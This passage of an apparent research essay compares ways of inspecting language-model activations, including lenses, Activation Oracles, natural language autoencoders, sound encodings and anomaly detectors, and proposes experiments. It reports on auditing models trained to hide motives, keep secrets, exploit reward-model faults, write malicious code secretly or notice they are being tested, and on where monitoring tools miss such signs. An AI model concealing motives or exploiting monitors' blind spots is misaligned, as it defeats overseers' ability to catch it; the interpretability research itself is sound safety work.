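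If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, 28 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point difference between two groups. Four groups of that size would require 112 people and about 1,230 hours of their time, including an hour each for the test.

The first group could then take a second course with a separately trained copy of the model, whose hidden states the experimenter has aligned with the original's. A group of beginners would take the same course. If the experienced participants needed as many sessions as the beginners to reach the same score, an inspector would have to relearn the skill for every new model.

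## Is it better to sense activations or to have them put into words?

The main alternative to learning to read activations by ear or touch is software that translates them into English. Anthropic already uses such translations to check new models before release. However, the translations are often wrong, and the wrong ones are as fluent as the correct ones.

### Reading a hidden state as vocabulary

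The logit lens applies a model's final step to a hidden state $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

$W_U$ has one row per token, and norm rescales the vector. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the final step reads "rabbit" from the first number and "mouse" from the second. If a middle layer represents "rabbit" as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens wrongly gives "mouse".

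The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in a hidden state at token $t$ changes the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

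In the example, $J_\ell$ swaps the two numbers back and the lens gives "rabbit". Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the top words are those the model is generally ready to output, whether or not it does.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two models that had been trained to misbehave. One wrote answers to suit the biases of reward models (programs that score answers during training), and its lists included "reward" and "bias". The other was inclined to write malicious code, and its lists included "secretly" and "trick". These examples don't show how often the lens works. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

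Someone reading long lists of words can easily pick out the ones that fit. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this when they applied the logit lens to a model that processes recordings. On a clip about a president who resigned, the lists included "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon", although the model's transcription was garbled and nearly empty. They then searched the lists from ten clips for unrelated words such as "banana" and "umbrella". The right concept appeared in 1 to 34 percent of the places they examined, compared with 0.12 percent for the unrelated words.

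### Asking another model

An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about activations. In the method of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the program adds an activation vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$ of each placeholder:

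$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$. Training used about a million examples with known answers, such as what instructions the model had received or which words came next.

The main tests used models trained to keep a secret. Some gave hints about a word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59 percent on it, against 52 percent. The oracle matched or beat the best method of any kind on three of four tasks, but it was often wrong, and its wrong answers showed no uncertainty.

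*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports much worse results on ordinary reasoning. Nearly half the oracle's answers were vague or generic. When a model was working out how to arrange plates, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering the letters in "BANANA".

They also gave a model puzzles with and without a necessary piece of information, and inserted identical words into its reasoning for both versions. The activations should have differed, but in 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. It had probably recovered the nearby words and based its answer on them. In another experiment, an oracle that received no activations did about as well or better, because it had already learned the facts.

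Some of these failures can be reduced. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that one oracle answered "No" to almost everything on a test for flattery, so its accuracy was 50 percent. Its relative preference for "Yes" still ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. On the secret-word task, they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left answers for only 19.4 percent of the cases. The filtered oracle therefore got about 18 percent of all cases right and gave no answer for most of the rest.

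### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Its verbaliser writes a description $z$ of an activation vector, and its reconstructor rebuilds the vector from $z$. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the pair by

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

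where AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ the average activation vector. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both models first learn from summaries written by another language model, which brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Without this step, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

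The most convincing result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and later found such data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which AI agents audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known faults in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Agents without an NLA found it in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

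That is a clear improvement, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it could have drawn on its own knowledge of the motive instead of reading it from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured NLAs.

### How often the words are wrong

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions from four published NLAs against the texts that had produced the activations. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the texts, and these claims took up 55 to 75 percent of the words. Even so, a separate model that saw only the descriptions answered questions about the texts' topic, tense or language with 79 to 86 percent accuracy.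 The rate of unsupported claims may overstate the problem, since a correct statement about what the model being described was planning may have no support in the text.

So the gist is often right, but the details are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to trust themes more than details, and to trust claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens.

A high reconstruction score can't guarantee true descriptions, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. If the verbaliser consistently swapped "king" and "queen", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same but the descriptions would mislead every reader. The generator that turned faces into sounds could likewise have exchanged one sound for another. In practice, translating Anthropic's descriptions into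 French barely lowered the score, so the verbaliser and reconstructor were mostly using the ordinary meanings of words.

Conversely, a true description may not reduce the reconstruction error. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation vector of length 1 points right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's best expected squared error is 2 with or without the description.

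Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader reject falsehoods. For each conversation, the test had one true account and several fluent rivals with a detail or two changed. A monitor's gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

where the floor is its score with evidence from the wrong conversation. A language model acting as monitor had these gains:

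| What the monitor read | Gain |
|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% to about 25% |
| Activation Oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens list | at most 7% |
| The conversation itself | 92% to 100% |

An inspector can usually read the conversation, so translating activations is useful only if it reveals something the conversation doesn't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) by having AI agents predict whether edits to real prompts would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Activation Oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders all failed to produce better predictions than reading the transcript. The NLA descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they described one as leading to the other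 for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Some evidence favors putting activations into words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B for a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's historical period. The model was usually more accurate when it read a few descriptions from a natural language autoencoder than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed knowledge that it couldn't otherwise report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. Bazzani and Mossing also substantially reduced false claims in the descriptions by briefly rewarding accuracy at the end of training, but rewarding it throughout made the descriptions vague.

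### The same criteria for both

| | Sensory encoding | Word list from a lens | Answer or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the person | hours for a few dozen patterns, perhaps years for a whole code | little | none to read it, some to know what to distrust |
| Time for one hidden state | about a second | a few seconds | seconds for an answer, 90 seconds for a long description |
| What gets through | what the rule keeps and the person notices | words the model is disposed to say | what the question asks, or what helps rebuild the vector |
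| Need for existing concepts | none to notice a change, but some to explain it | one token per concept | anything language can express |
| Typical error | missing or misreading a difference | reading too much into a stray word | believing a fluent falsehood |

Reading an NLA description of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, takes about 90 seconds. At roughly one bit per character, the description contains some 2,000 bits. In the best experiment Miller collected, listeners got 7.2 bits from each sound. Even if they could do that every second, they would get only about 650 bits in 90 seconds. Words therefore convey more about a single hidden state, though much of it is false.

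A fixed sensory encoding can't invent details such as a king or a banana, but listeners can still draw false conclusions from it. Some people who tried Füllemann's *Dialog* felt sorry for the model, a feeling the mapping did not encode. An auditor can check written claims and count the errors, as Lek and colleagues did. A listener's mistaken impression is much harder to catch unless the listener has to give a definite answer.

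### What words may miss

The most interesting argument for sensory encodings is that they might reveal an anomaly nobody has named. Putting activations into words loses information. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors, could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor.

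But a sensory encoding that reduces thousands of numbers to a handful could easily miss the anomaly too. A designer could add a number that measures how unusual the whole vector is, but then software would find the anomaly and the person would only hear the alarm.

A better argument for sensing activations is that it can follow how they change over time. NLAs are too slow to describe every token of a long transcript, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response when they looked for signs that a model recognised it was being tested. In one scenario, the descriptions showed such signs less often than the model's own words did, apparently because the relevant passages were short. If a sign lasts for 20 tokens in a response of 5,000, a random sample of 50 misses it 82 percent of the time. At 50 tokens a second, a sound could cover the whole response in under two minutes.

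Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text before describing them, which reduced the computation needed. This helped reveal invented facts that ran through a whole passage, but made it harder to recover a secret word represented mainly at one place. Averaging also removes the order of events, so a signal that flickers on and off looks the same as one that switches on halfway. A listener could hear the difference immediately, but a line chart would also show it, so sound has an advantage here over words but not over every other display.

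### Blind researchers

Heatmaps, projections and attribution graphs exclude people who can't see them. Sound could help, but sonification has served blind users poorly. *Natural Language Interaction for Morphology-Aware Audification* (Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt, 2026) describes a survey of 57 sonification tools, of which only four active tools and five discontinued or older ones were designed explicitly for blind and low-vision people. Most of the others depended on screens full of plots and sliders.

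Accessibility is also an argument for words, because a screen reader can speak an NLA description without adaptation. But a screen reader reads one item at a time, so hearing a feature's strength as a number for each of 1,000 tokens would take many minutes. A tone that rises and falls with the feature's strength could convey the pattern in seconds, and the user could then ask for a description of the interesting part.

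Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt have built such a combination for scientific recordings. Their program compresses 125 minutes of earthquake data into 1.4 seconds of sound, finds the main shock and four aftershocks, and lets the user ask to hear any of them separately. A language model explains the sound in text. It receives only values the program has calculated, never the raw signal, so there is less room for invention than when an oracle is asked about a vector. But the language model has no access to the sound, so it can't confirm that its description matches. Tests with blind users were still under way in July 2026.

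For a blind researcher, a tone should be compared with other non-visual tools. It may be the fastest way for them to get information that a sighted colleague already gets from a chart.

### Searching without a display

The best argument against sensory encodings is that software can search the raw activations directly. If someone has labelled examples, a linear probe can learn what distinguishes them. Without labels, a program can collect activation vectors from normal use and measure how far a new one lies from them:

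$$D^2 = (h - \bar h)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar h)$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates usually vary together. For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A deviation of 1 contributes 0.01 to $D^2$ in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. The two deviations would look or sound equally large on a display that uses one scale for both coordinates.

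The program can do this for every token and layer without being limited by human fatigue, and nobody has to compress the vector to a few bits first. It will also flag harmless rarities, such as a recipe in an unusual language, and $D^2$ doesn't explain what is wrong, so someone still has to investigate. An NLA description can suggest a hypothesis, whereas a strange sound mostly just confirms that the vector is unusual.

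A display would still be needed if people could use it to find patterns that software missed. But no experiment has yet shown people using sound or touch to find a pattern in a language model's activations that a general anomaly detector had missed.

### A test on the same activations

Denamganaï's hint task would suit a direct comparison, because running the model again without the hint shows whether the hint changed its answer. All participants would see the question, the hint and the model's answer. One group would also read an NLA description of a hidden state, and another would hear or feel an encoding of the same state. Two control groups, one for each method, would get descriptions or stimuli from unrelated questions to provide a baseline. A linear probe would show how well the hint's effect can be predicted from the full hidden-state vector.

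Both main groups should spend the same total time, including practice with feedback. Readers need practice too, since they have to learn which kinds of claim to ignore. The experimenter should run the task once with a single hidden state per question and once with two minutes per question. Two minutes is enough for one long description or for dozens of sounds from different tokens, so the second version would let the sensory group benefit from getting through tokens faster.

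The hint task doesn't test whether people can detect anomalies that lack a name. To test this, the experimenter could disturb the model during one of four stretches of text and ask participants which one. Half the disturbances would add a vector for a familiar concept, as Bazzani and Mossing did with 58 concepts. The other half would add a vector in a random direction, adjusted to change the model's output by about as much. Readers should do well on the familiar concepts. If listeners beat both the readers and an anomaly detector given the same vectors on the random directions, sensory encodings would have a use that neither words nor software could replace.
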